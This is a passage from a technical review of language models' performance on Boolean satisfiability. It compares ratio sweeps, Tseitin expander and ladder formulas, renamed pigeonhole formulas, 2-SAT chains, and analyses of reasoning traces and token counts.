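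In a small additional test on graph colouring, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60 on graphs of size 30. Its recall was 0.76 for one label, which implies about 0.78 for the other. If its errors on the two members of a pair had been independent, ADR would have been 0.76 × 0.78, or 0.59, which is almost exactly the observed value. A model that relied on surface cues would tend to give both members the same label and so get only one right, which would push ADR well below that product. GPT-5's errors therefore look more like occasional slips than the result of relying on surface cues.

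Checking the assignments that models give would be an even stricter test. Zhang and colleagues report that models with a higher ADR also gave valid assignments more often. A random assignment has less than a two-in-a-million chance of satisfying a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses, so a model that regularly gives valid assignments cannot be guessing. Requiring both a valid assignment for the satisfiable formula and the correct label for the unsatisfiable one would make a high ADR much harder to reach by luck, though a model could still guess the "unsatisfiable" label. The article does not report such a combined score.

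### Why only one of the two sweeps has a dip

Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about 10 per cent around the threshold and then recovered, while Zhang and colleagues found that for most models it did not recover after falling. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies differ in formula size, task, scoring and the direction of the models' bias.

Scoring can change the shape of the curve even if the model behaves identically. Imagine a model that returns an assignment without checking it, or gives up if the formula looks too long. At a low ratio, 90 per cent of its assignments are valid and it never gives up. At the crossover point it gives up on 10 per cent of formulas, and where a solution exists, a tenth of its assignments are valid. At a high ratio, where 2 per cent of formulas are satisfiable, it gives up on 80 per cent. Suppose that one study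 requires a witness and treats giving up as "unsatisfiable", while the other scores only the label and the model writes "satisfiable" even when it gives up:

| Ratio | Score with a witness required | Score for the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 100% |
| Crossover point | 9.5% | 50% |
| High | 78% | 2% |

The first column has a deep dip and the second falls steadily, although the model did the same thing in both cases. The example is artificial, but the first scoring rule is close to the one Hazra and colleagues used for the search version, and the second is close to the one Zhang and colleagues used.

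Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Hazra and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked only for the decision. Their models must have answered "unsatisfiable" fairly often at high ratios, while most of the models tested at 75 variables almost never did. The instructions and most of the models differ, so it is hard to say what causes this difference in bias.

Size matters most for the reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 did well on formulas of up to ten variables, whereas DeepSeek-reasoner's accuracy on pairs was near 0.5 from 25 variables upwards. A model can search successfully on small formulas and fail on large ones without its accuracy dipping near the crossover point at either size. It may solve small formulas at every ratio but fail on large ones wherever it has to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so that its accuracy there follows the share of satisfiable formulas.

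The two sweeps therefore don't show that the difficulty peak appears at ten variables and vanishes at 75. A proper comparison would have to give the same models the same prompt at both sizes, require witnesses and use closely spaced ratios around each size's crossover point. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), a study of graph neural networks, already chooses its clause counts for each size with an adjusted version of Crawford and Auton's formula. That formula is unreliable at ten variables, so one would have to measure the crossover point there directly.

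### Models newer than GPT-5

No published sweep over α appears to include a model released after GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues submitted their article in September 2025, and GPT-5 is the newest model in it. In July 2026, Verma named only two earlier studies that varied the ratio near the threshold, both by Hazra and colleagues. GPT-5's failure to finish at 50 variables and the bias of the older models therefore do not show what later models can do.

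An appendix to *BeyondBench* lists generator settings with four to twelve variables and ratios from 2.5 to 4.5. These settings would not reach the transition either, since the crossover point is at about 4.7 even with twelve variables.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. On the SAT puzzles, all six models solved the first two levels and most failed from the third onward, but GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels. A pass requires a complete assignment that satisfies every clause, so a model can't pass by guessing yes or no.

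The test shows that GPT-5 Pro finds satisfying assignments where the other models don't. It can't show whether the model's accuracy changes near the crossover point, because the levels combine the number of variables with the number of clauses and the results are reported by level, not by α. The test also gives no credit for recognising an unsatisfiable formula, so it can't show whether GPT-5 Pro is biased towards "satisfiable".

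Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that reasons algorithmically should get worse gradually as puzzles become harder, and that an abrupt collapse suggests reliance on heuristics. This does not follow for SAT, because near the crossover point a good backtracking solver's search doubles in length with about every 20 additional variables. If the solver had a fixed limit on steps, or a small chance of error at each one, its accuracy would also collapse over a few formula sizes.

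## Formulas that separate solver difficulty from the clause-to-variable ratio

In random 3-SAT, the clause-to-variable ratio α and the amount of work a solver has to do change together near the threshold, so varying α can't show which of the two a model responds to. Separating them requires formulas that have the same ratio but require very different amounts of solver work.

Random formulas small enough for most language models to handle are of little use for separating solver difficulty from the clause-to-variable ratio, because a good solver barely has to search on them, whatever their ratio. Researchers therefore use structured formulas, for which theorems establish how hard they are to refute.

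### Parity constraints on a graph

Tseitin formulas, which G. S. Tseitin introduced in the 1960s, are built from graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Each edge becomes a variable. Each vertex has a charge of 0 or 1, and the formula requires the number of true edges at that vertex to be even if the charge is 0 and odd if it is 1.

Take four vertices A, B, C and D, each joined to the other three. Call the six edges p (AB), q (AC), r (AD), s (BC), t (BD) and u (CD). If A has charge 1 and the others have charge 0, the formula makes four demands:

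- A: an odd number of p, q and r are true.
- B: an even number of p, s and t are true.
- C: an even number of q, s and u are true.
- D: an even number of r, t and u are true.

No assignment meets all four demands. Every edge has two ends, so adding up the true edges at each vertex counts every true edge twice and gives an even total. The demands require one odd number and three even ones, whose total is odd. Filmus, Lauria and colleagues (2014) note in *From Small Space to Small Width in Resolution* that the same argument works for any graph whose charges add up to an odd number. If the graph is connected and its charges add up to an even number, the formula is satisfiable, so changing the charge of a single vertex changes the label.

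To write the demand at A in clauses, one excludes the four combinations with an even number of true edges:

(p ∨ q ∨ r), (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r), (¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r), (p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r).

The other vertices also need four clauses each, which makes 16 clauses over six variables, or α = 2.67. Any graph with three edges at every vertex has this ratio, because V vertices give 4V clauses and 1.5V variables.

Setting r to true and every other variable to false satisfies every clause except (¬r ∨ t ∨ u), at D. Connected graphs of any size have assignments that violate only one clause, so careless checking could again produce a bias towards "satisfiable".

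### Why expanders are hard and ladders are easy

A resolution proof has to use the constraints of all the vertices, because the rest can always be satisfied if any one is left out. If the proof starts by combining A and B, their shared edge p cancels, leaving the constraint that an odd number of q, r, s and t are true. In general, combining a group of vertices leaves a parity constraint on the edges that connect the group to the rest of the graph. A parity constraint on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, so four edges need eight clauses and 20 edges need more than half a million.

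In an expander graph, the number of edges leaving any group of vertices, up to a certain group size, is at least a fixed multiple of the number of vertices in the group. Combining vertices one after another therefore produces an enormous number of clauses. A second argument rules out cleverer proofs that would avoid this.

Each clause in a proof has a smallest group of vertices whose constraints imply it. That group is one vertex for a clause of the original formula and the whole graph for the final contradiction. A resolution step produces a clause whose group is at most as large as the groups of its two parent clauses combined, so some clause in the proof has a group containing between one third and two thirds of the vertices.

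This clause must include every edge that leads out of its group. Suppose it omits one, and let v be that edge's endpoint in the group. Because the group is as small as possible, some assignment makes the clause false while meeting every demand in the group except the one at v. Flipping the omitted edge meets the demand at v without affecting the rest of the group, and the clause is still false. This contradicts the assumption that the clause follows from the group's demands.

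Every proof for an expander therefore contains a very long clause. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed that if a formula made of short clauses has a short resolution proof, it also has a proof without very long clauses. So the proofs for expanders are exponentially long, which Urquhart first proved in 1987.

A ladder graph consists of two rails joined by rungs. A cut straight across it severs only two edges, so a proof can proceed from one end to the other while tracking only a few edges at a time. A backtracking solver can also split the ladder in half by setting the two rail edges in the middle. Only one half then has an odd total charge, and the solver can ignore the other because it is satisfiable. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) illustrates this kind of split on a small graph. There are four ways to set the two edges,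 and each leaves a ladder half as long, so a solver that always chose the middle would need about k² branches for k rungs.

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 2 for a ladder of any length and grows in proportion to the number of vertices in an expander. De Colnet and Mengel proved that the kind of resolution proof DPLL produces can stay short only if treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of vertices. Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024), in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL*, found that the running time of CDCL solvers on related parity formulas grew exponentially with treewidth.

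### Two graphs with nearly the same ratio

Verma used this contrast to test language models. The expander formulas come from random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are very likely to be expanders, although Verma did not check each one. The ladder formulas have a slightly lower ratio because the four corner vertices have only two edges each. At the sizes used in the accuracy test, α is between 2.4 and 2.55 for ladders and 2.67 for expanders. All the formulas in both families are unsatisfiable and have at most three literals per clause.

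Verma first measured how many conflicts the CDCL solver Glucose needed. The last column covers random unsatisfiable formulas with a much higher ratio.

| Variables (approx.) | Median conflicts, expander | Median conflicts, ladder | Median conflicts, random at α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 |
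| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At 60 variables, the mean number of conflicts is 51 times as high for expanders as for ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers. For MiniSat, which Hazra and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used to label the formulas in their tests, the factor at this size is 227.

Verma then gave 243 formulas to three models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Mistral Large 3. The set contained 60 expander formulas, 60 ladder formulas, 60 random unsatisfiable formulas at α = 6, 60 random satisfiable formulas at α = 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. The models received each formula as a list of clauses and had to answer with only the label, and a missing label counted as wrong. A model whose difficulties followed the length of the shortest proof should have done better on ladders than on expanders. To confirm this pattern, Verma required a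 difference of at least 20 percentage points in two of the three models, along with fewer correct answers on formulas that caused more conflicts.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 | Ratio-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random satisfiable, α = 3 | 92% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% | 0% |
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% | 0% |
| Random unsatisfiable, α = 6 | 27% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

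The prediction failed. Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladders (p = 0.015) and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better (p = 0.06), but Llama 4 Maverick did 32 points worse (p < 0.001). Pooled over the three models, the gap was 1.7 points (p = 0.74). The models answered correctly slightly more often on unsatisfiable formulas where Glucose encountered more conflicts (correlation +0.15).

The pooled gap is small because it averages large effects of the graph in opposite directions. At least the two Llama models evidently responded to something that distinguishes ladders from expanders, but it did not make the same formulas hard for both. Mistral's gap is less certain. It amounts to ten formulas, and the model gave no label for about 36 of the unsatisfiable ones, so a difference in how often it failed to answer could explain the gap.

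The results also count against the ratio-only rule. A model that followed it would have correctly called every random formula at α = 6 unsatisfiable. Instead, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 did worst on these formulas, and Llama 3.3 did worse only on expanders. Llama 4 Maverick called every random formula satisfiable at both ratios. The very low accuracy on random unsatisfiable formulas, which produce few conflicts, also explains most of the odd positive correlation between conflicts and accuracy. A correlation within each family would better show whether individual formulas that are harder for a solver are also harder for models.

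Search with a constant rate of mistakes does not fit the results well either. At the middle size, around 18 variables, expanders cause 3.4 times as many conflicts as ladders. If Llama 3.3 searched like Glucose and made mistakes at the same rate per conflict on both, its 38 per cent on ladders would imply about 4 per cent (0.38^3.4) on expanders, but it scored 18 per cent. Lucky guesses at the labels could have raised both figures, but they can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick did much better on the expanders.

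### What the comparison leaves open

The factor of 51 applies to formulas that were not in the accuracy test. The expander formulas in that test had 12, 18 or 24 variables, where the median conflict counts differ by a factor of only about 3.5. Verma had required a factor of ten for a clear separation, and the medians differ that much only at 48 and 60 variables. Larger formulas would have tested solver difficulty more strongly, but Verma reports that accuracy approaches its floor at those sizes, which would hide any difference in accuracy between the families.

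Another weakness is that the set contains no satisfiable Tseitin formulas, so accuracy on expanders and ladders is just the share of formulas that a model labels unsatisfiable. That share may depend on the formulas' appearance. The ladder's corners contribute eight clauses with two literals, a third of all its clauses at the smallest size, while every expander clause has three literals. A model that associated short clauses with one label would show a gap without reasoning about the contradiction. Changing one charge in each graph would give a satisfiable partner with the same number of variables and clauses, like the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues. If a model still labelled ladders more accurately than expanders on such pairs, a difference in bias could not explain the gap.

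Even a large gap would show only that a model struggled with long resolution proofs. Someone who recognised the parity demands could add up the charges and refute an expander as easily as a ladder. Chew and colleagues note that proof systems other than resolution can easily refute Tseitin formulas of any treewidth. A model that used this shortcut would reason correctly and show no gap. The three models did not use it reliably, since they missed about two thirds of the Tseitin formulas, but a stronger model might.

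Asking for a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable would help tell these cases apart. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, show that one can test models this way. Their models write proofs in a simple formal language, and a program checks each step and finds the first real error. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 35 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94 per cent, so the requirement is feasible for reasoning models. Verma's harness does not require a proof, so any correct label could be a guess.

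The accuracy results are also weak evidence about reasoning models. Verma ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, but it gave no usable label for 189 of the 243 formulas, and Verma left it out of the main analysis. None of the three remaining models is a frontier reasoning model. GPT-5 did far better than the general-purpose models on Zhang and colleagues' 25-variable pairs, so a strong reasoning model might well behave differently on expanders and ladders. Verma also counted the tokens another reasoning model wrote, and that number did not consistently follow the solver's conflict count either.

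Tseitin formulas are very unlike random 3-SAT at the threshold. A random formula with 24 variables and α = 2.67 would almost certainly be satisfiable, and it would have no parity constraints for a model to recognize. Verma's results show that formulas that are hard for solvers aren't necessarily hard for models, but difficulty for models could still track solver difficulty on random formulas. Testing this would require random formulas with the same n, α and label but very different conflict counts, and a model that can handle the larger formulas where such differences exist.

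### Graph structure at a fixed number of clauses

Jiang and Cai's workshop paper *Beyond Clause Count* (2026) seems at first to contradict Verma. They tested models on several families of Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses and found some substantially harder than others. They also tested chains of implications and random 3-SAT, and found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one label. They conclude that clause and variable counts are not enough to explain model performance, and suggest proof length as a better guide to difficulty.

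Jiang and Cai fix the number of clauses, but the number of variables, the prompt length and the number of literals per clause vary between families. The clause-to-variable ratio therefore varies too. For example, a Tseitin formula with 64 clauses has 32 variables if every vertex has two edges, 24 if every vertex has three, and 16 if every vertex has four, which gives ratios of 2, 2.67 and 4. Verma keeps both the ratio and the length of the longest clause nearly constant and compares the results with conflict counts for individual formulas, a comparison that Jiang and Cai leave to future work.

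The findings are compatible, and both studies found that the graph behind a formula can change a model's accuracy even if the formula's size hardly changes. Verma also found that the graph that is harder for a solver is not always harder for a model. The differences Jiang and Cai found could therefore come from proof length, prompt length, or another feature that varies between their families.

### Renaming the pigeons

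A pigeonhole formula states that k + 1 pigeons sit in k holes with no two sharing a hole. This is impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that refuting it by resolution takes exponentially long. The solver Glucose needs seven conflicts with three holes and 7,100 with seven holes. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 nevertheless labelled all three pigeonhole formulas in Verma's main test correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick got one right.

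Three formulas are too few to prove much, so Verma ran a second test with the two Llama models, using the pigeonhole formulas for three to seven holes. Each formula appears in its standard order and in 15 altered versions, with the variables renumbered and the clauses and their literals reordered. These changes don't affect the label or the length of the shortest resolution proof.

Llama 3.3 labelled all five standard versions correctly but only five of the 75 altered ones. Its accuracy fell by 87 to 100 percentage points on each formula, with an average of 93. Llama 4 Maverick got all the standard versions wrong and recognised only a third of the altered versions of the smallest formula.

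Backtracking search can't explain why Llama 3.3 got the standard versions right but not the altered ones, because the largest formula takes thousands of conflicts either way. The model more likely recognised a famous formula from its usual layout. It may then have recalled the label or used the counting argument that there are more pigeons than holes. Both methods avoid search but depend on seeing which problem the clauses describe.

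Verma tested whether layout alone was enough to make Llama 3.3 call a formula unsatisfiable, using 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. The model wrongly called nine of them unsatisfiable, compared with one of 48 random satisfiable formulas with the same n and α. The resemblance sometimes misled the model, but it would have got all 48 wrong if it labelled every formula with that layout unsatisfiable. The evidence comes from only five basic formulas, so even a drop in all five gives p = 0.0625 on a two-sided sign test.

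Verma did not rename the variables in the Tseitin formulas, so the differences between ladders and expanders might partly depend on how the generator numbers the edges. Repeating the comparison with random numbering would be a simple way to check this.

### Long chains that a solver finds easy

Es-sebbani and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (ICML 2026) and use formulas that are easy for every solver. Their benchmark consists of structured 2-SAT formulas, which a program can solve in linear time. The researchers therefore argue on their conference slides that failures reveal a gap in reasoning rather than in search.

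A clause with two literals works as a pair of implications. (¬a ∨ b), for instance, means that if a is true then b is true, and that if b is false then a is false. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable's truth implies its falsehood and its falsehood implies its truth. The smallest example in the benchmark's style has four clauses:

(¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ ¬a), (a ∨ c), (¬c ∨ a).

In a contradiction cycle, if a is true, then b is true, so a is false. If a is false, then c is true, so a is true. The benchmark lengthens these cycles by adding variables. A cycle with L variables has L + 1 clauses, so its clause-to-variable ratio stays just above 1. A backtracking solver meets only two conflicts however long the cycle is, one for each value of the first variable it tries.

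Three other families are satisfiable. In the equivalence family, some variables are free and each of the others must equal a free variable or its negation. The backbone family forces certain variables to fixed values. The bridge family has one group of clauses with only positive literals, another with only negative literals, and a single clause connecting them. Setting the first group's variables to true and the second's to false satisfies every clause except the connecting one, so at least one of these values must change.

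Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. They turned each clause into a sentence about, for example, people joining teams or doors being open. Each figure below covers ten formulas in six wordings. For satisfiable formulas, the second number is the share for which the model gave a valid witness.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
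| Contradiction cycle, 5 clauses | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Contradiction cycle, 50 clauses | 12% | 82% | 57% |
| Contradiction cycle, 100 clauses | 20% | 77% | 40% |
| Equivalences, 10 clauses | 100% / 2% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 83% |
| Equivalences, 50 clauses | 93% / 0% | 98% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| Bridge, 100 clauses | 100% / 2% | 92% / 23% | 100% / 53% |

The contradiction cycles show that a formula can become much harder for a model while the solver's conflict count stays at two. The conflict count is a poor measure of the work here because the number of steps needed to follow the chain grows in proportion to its length. A model that occasionally slipped while following the implications would be less accurate on longer cycles. If such slips alone explained GPT-OSS-120B's 57 per cent accuracy at 50 clauses, we would expect about 32 per cent at 100 clauses. It scored 40 per cent, but with only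 ten different formulas at each length, that is hard to distinguish from 32 per cent.

Long prompts could produce the same decline. To separate the two effects, Es-sebbani and colleagues added 25 irrelevant clauses to contradiction cycles of 75 and compared the results with unpadded cycles of 75 and 100. None of the differences was significant, so this comparison can't show whether chain length or text length matters more.

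In the satisfiable families, a model can label a formula correctly without giving a valid witness. On equivalences with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B always gave the right label but gave a valid witness for only 8 per cent of the formulas. Llama 3.3 almost never gave a valid one, and its near-perfect labels reflect its strong bias towards "satisfiable". GPT-OSS-120B did more than guess, because a formula with 50 such clauses has 25 variables that must match a free one, and a random assignment therefore satisfies it about once in 33 million attempts.

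The models did worse on equivalence formulas with a high proportion of free variables, even though each additional free variable doubles the number of solutions. With the number of clauses fixed at 20, there are always ten dependent variables, so the share of assignments that are solutions stays at one in 1,024, and random guessing would have worked equally well on all of these formulas. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that the models depend on simplifying groups of equivalent variables, which helps more when a few free variables determine many others.

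### Changes that preserve the meaning

Es-sebbani and colleagues also changed the formulas in ways that should not affect a careful reasoner. Shuffling the clauses significantly changed accuracy in all four families. It improved accuracy on equivalences, perhaps because placing related clauses together leads a model to settle on a wrong grouping too early. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy on the three satisfiable families. But 20 equivalence clauses with 30 irrelevant ones could be easier than 50 equivalence clauses, so accuracy depends on the formula's structure as well as its length.

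In another test, the researchers joined a backbone formula of 50 clauses to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. A solver could treat the two halves separately, and someone who noticed the repetition could reuse the first solution. The doubled formula was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different clauses, and they rarely mentioned the repetition in their written reasoning.

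Accuracy varied little across six fixed wordings that turned each clause into one sentence, such as one about doors, lights or party guests. It fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote the clauses as passages of a detective, spy or heist story. This drop may reflect difficulty extracting the clauses from the story rather than worse reasoning about them. Llama 3.3's performance, by contrast, collapsed on pigeonhole formulas that had only been renamed. The results probably differ because the pigeonhole formula is a textbook example with a familiar layout, while these 2-SAT formulas were newly generated and had no familiar layout to recognise.

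## What reasoning traces and token counts show

A backtracking solver that makes no mistakes is equally accurate at every ratio, but it needs more steps near the crossover point. A model's effort therefore shows more directly than its accuracy whether it searches as a solver does. Researchers can look for signs of search in a reasoning model's written steps or count its tokens. Both are better evidence than the branch counts that Zhang and colleagues asked models to report.

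### Two traces of one formula

Hazra and colleagues read traces from R1 and other models and marked the passages that match steps of known search algorithms. They call the analysis qualitative and don't report how many traces they read or how often each behaviour occurred. The three annotated traces they print all come from failed attempts. In two of them, R1 and GPT-4o wrongly label the same satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The formula has ten variables and 30 clauses, so α is 3, and 16 of its 1,024 possible assignments satisfy it.

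R1 first looks for clauses with a single literal and for variables that occur with only one sign, but the formula has neither. It then counts how often each variable occurs and starts to guess. Its first values are x₁₀ false, x₇ true and x₉ false. These clauses matter for what follows:

- Clause 7: (x₉ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅)
- Clause 10: (¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₂)
- Clause 13: (x₄ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₅)
- Clause 16: (¬x₅ ∨ x₁ ∨ x₆)
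- Clause 18: (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄)
- Clause 22: (¬x₆ ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₄)

R1 sets x₅ to true, and clause 13 then forces x₄ to be true. Before choosing a value for x₆, R1 works out that making it true would satisfy seven clauses but force x₁ to be true through clause 22. It sets x₆ to true, and later finds that clause 10 forces x₁ to be false because x₂ is already false. R1 traces this conflict to x₆ and changes x₆ to false. Now clause 16 requires x₁ to be true, and clause 10 still requires it to be false. Both values of x₆ have failed, so R1 goes back to x₅ and makes it false.

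Up to this point R1 has done what DPLL would do. Both conflicts are real, and x₅ is the right variable to revise because the value of x₄ followed from it. But the trace also contains two mistakes. R1 concludes that x₃ must be true from a clause that x₉ has already satisfied. After it takes back its value for x₆, it still treats x₃ as true, although nothing supports that value any longer, and uses it to derive that x₂ is false. Both mistakes are harmless because two other readings of the same clauses would have made x₂ false whatever the value of x₃.

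The third mistake leads R1 to miss the answer. With x₅ and x₉ false, clause 7 forces x₄ to be false. R1 then wrongly infers that clause 18 requires x₅ to be true, although x₁₀ is false, which already satisfies the clause. It treats this as a contradiction and abandons the branch, which contains six of the 16 solutions. The simplest of the six makes x₇ true and every other variable false. R1 then tries x₁₀ as true but finds none of the other ten solutions and leaves part of the search tree unexplored. It concludes that the formula may be unsatisfiable because every path it tried has failed.

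R1's search had led it to the right place, but it then misread one clause and went wrong. Hazra and colleagues report similar errors, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses. Misreading a clause can produce a wrong label even when the rest of the search is sound. R1 also often stops searching early, and any answer of "unsatisfiable" it gives then is a guess.

GPT-4o goes through the clauses once, in order, and sets a variable whenever a clause is not yet true. It makes x₁₀ true for the first clause and x₇ true for the second. No solution has both of these values, so the attempt can't succeed unless GPT-4o changes at least one of them. At clause 18, all three literals are false. Instead of changing an earlier choice, GPT-4o concludes that no satisfying assignment can exist because the variables are already fixed, and answers "unsatisfiable".

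GPT-4o's pass may not be typical of models without reasoning training. In an appendix, Hazra and colleagues describe the usual strategy as backtracking on clause lists and trial and error on menus. But in some of those outputs the model names a method and never carries it out, so a mention of backtracking is weak evidence that the model backtracked.

In the third printed trace, R1 works on a menu puzzle and ends with the opposite error. No order can please all the guests, but R1 returns one anyway. Its search is looser here, with some backtracking and some local search, in which it swaps dishes to satisfy whoever is still unhappy. Hazra and colleagues think that R1 has trouble turning the menu into something like a list of clauses and that its ability depends on familiar formats. This matters because their main accuracy curves come from the menu puzzle, while the trace that most resembles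 DPLL comes from a different format.

### From single traces to counts

One trace is enough to show that R1 can write a correct stretch of backtracking search on a formula it is very unlikely to have seen before, but not how often it does so. Readers looking for known algorithms in a trace may also credit the model with a more specific method than the text supports. For instance, Hazra and colleagues credit R1 with a solver heuristic that picks the variable occurring most often in the shortest clauses. But every clause has three literals at the start, so R1 has only counted occurrences.

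SAT would allow a stricter analysis because a program can check each step of R1's reasoning. The program could extract each value R1 assigns, test whether the cited clause forces it, and record whether each abandoned branch had failed. Researchers could compare the resulting error rate per step with how R1's accuracy falls as searches get longer.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* uses a simpler, automated analysis, in which a program tags each sentence by its word patterns as, for example, assigning a value, checking a clause, backtracking or giving the final answer. The tags do not show whether a sentence is correct. The study covers five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama3 and OLMo2 families, and compares traces generated from the same formula and prompt.

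On satisfiable formulas, three models used a larger share of backtracking sentences when they were wrong than when they were right. The shares were 3.9 and 2.1 per cent for Llama3-8B, 1.8 and 0.6 per cent for Llama3-70B, and 3.2 and 0.9 per cent for OLMo2-13B. Frequent backtracking in a trace therefore does not indicate a successful search. The formula is the same in each comparison, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. A bad early choice could explain it, since it gives a model more to undo.

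Other differences depend on which models are compared. Wrong traces by Llama3-8B had about 40 sentences, while correct traces by Qwen3-14B had 60. The wrong traces also began their final answer earlier, 77 per cent of the way through rather than 90. Both kinds mentioned about the same number of clauses. When the correct traces came from Llama3-70B instead, the wrong ones were no longer shorter, so much of the difference in length probably reflects the writing styles of the Llama and Qwen families.

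When models fail on unsatisfiable formulas, they usually claim confidently that the formula is satisfiable. In traces with this error, they check candidate assignments more and search for contradictions less than in correct traces. A score based on such features, excluding those that refer to the answer, ranked a wrong trace above a correct one 80 to 91 per cent of the time. When the score used only the sentences before the final answer, the figure fell to between 51 and 57 per cent, where 50 is chance. The difference in procedure is therefore hard to detect while the model is still working.

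*The Tell-Tale Trace* then tests whether a different procedure would help. Llama3-70B had correctly labelled only 13.3 per cent of a set of unsatisfiable formulas. Prompting it to split into cases, follow the forced values and look for contradictions raised this to 85 per cent and corrected 44 of 52 false claims of satisfiability. Prompting it only to try again corrected six. The share of sentences about contradictions in its traces also rose with the new procedure, from 6.6 to 11.0 per cent.

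The successful prompt also includes a hint that the formula may be unsatisfiable and an instruction to try to prove it. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model that simply followed the hint and answered "unsatisfiable" would score as well as one that found a proof. The prompt's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model could refute the formulas and had chosen the wrong method. Testing the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show whether the model was only following the hint. If Llama3-70B began to call those unsatisfiable, the prompt's main effect would have been to reverse the model's bias.

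### How much R1 writes

Hazra and colleagues found that R1 generated more tokens for longer prompts, while the other models generated about the same number whatever the prompt's length. How R1's token count depends on α is less clear, because they describe it in two ways. In the discussion, they report more reasoning tokens in the harder regions, which suggests that the count peaks where a solver's running time does. In the plot's caption, they write that the count rises with α and stays high above the threshold, where MiniSat becomes fast again. They explain that R1 tries several approaches before it concludes that a formula is unsatisfiable.

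R1's token count rises with α and then levels off, whereas a backtracking solver's effort peaks near the threshold and then falls. R1 could still be backtracking. A ten-variable formula has 43 clauses at α = 4.3 and 110 at α = 11, so R1 could search much less at high ratios and still write more.

Unsatisfiable formulas take more search than satisfiable ones, and they become more common as α rises, so the average trace length should rise for that reason too. Looking only at unsatisfiable formulas with ten variables would remove this effect. A backtracking solver needs fewer branches on these formulas as α increases. If R1's tokens per clause also fell, that would be good evidence of a similar search, but if they stayed the same, R1 would more likely be rereading the formula a fixed number of times.

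The ratio itself is the least plausible explanation. A model that used a high ratio as a sign of unsatisfiability could answer quickly, so its output should get shorter above the crossover point. The long traces there suggest that R1 does not rely on the ratio-only rule, or at least that it keeps reasoning after applying it. The limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens could also flatten the curve if many attempts reached it.

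Hazra and colleagues describe the growth with prompt length as polynomial and interpret it as R1 adapting the depth of its reasoning to the input. The formulas have at most 110 clauses, which makes polynomial growth difficult to distinguish from exponential growth. If the growth is polynomial and continues on larger formulas, R1 will eventually write too little, because the backtracking search required near the threshold grows exponentially.

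### Nemotron on expanders and ladders

Verma tested the link between tokens and solver effort more directly, using the expander and ladder formulas, which have nearly the same ratio but need very different numbers of conflicts. He wrote down the design before collecting the results. He used the provider's count of output tokens, which includes the final answer. He ran the three models from the accuracy test and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter reasoning model. Nemotron's first run used the original formulas with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and its second used new, larger formulas with twice that limit.

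| Token limit | Median tokens, expander | Median tokens, ladder | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8,385 | 9,998 | 0.012 |
| 32,768 | 19,976 | 17,889 | 0.17 |

If token counts followed solver effort, expanders should have taken more tokens than ladders. In the first run they took fewer, and the difference remained significant after correction for two comparisons (p = 0.023). In the second run they took about 12 per cent more, which could easily be chance with only 24 formulas in each family. The three other models did not show the expected difference either. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, Llama 4 Maverick wrote fewer on expanders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

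Verma also looked within each family, where the graph type is fixed. In the first run, Nemotron wrote more on expanders that caused more conflicts (rank correlation 0.33). But larger expanders have both more conflicts and more clauses, and correcting for the number of clauses reduced the correlation to −0.01, as we would expect if the model wrote more simply because it had more to read. R1's raw token counts could mislead in the same way.

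A solver needs fewer conflicts on random unsatisfiable formulas at α = 6 than on any other unsatisfiable family. In the first run, Nemotron labeled 28 of these formulas, reached the token limit on all 28, and wrongly called 27 of them satisfiable. Every label it gave to random satisfiable formulas was correct. The unsatisfiable formulas have 2.25 times as many clauses as expanders with the same number of variables, so length may again partly explain the results. R1 and Nemotron both write at length on formulas well above the threshold, where a solver finishes quickly.

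### What the token limit hides

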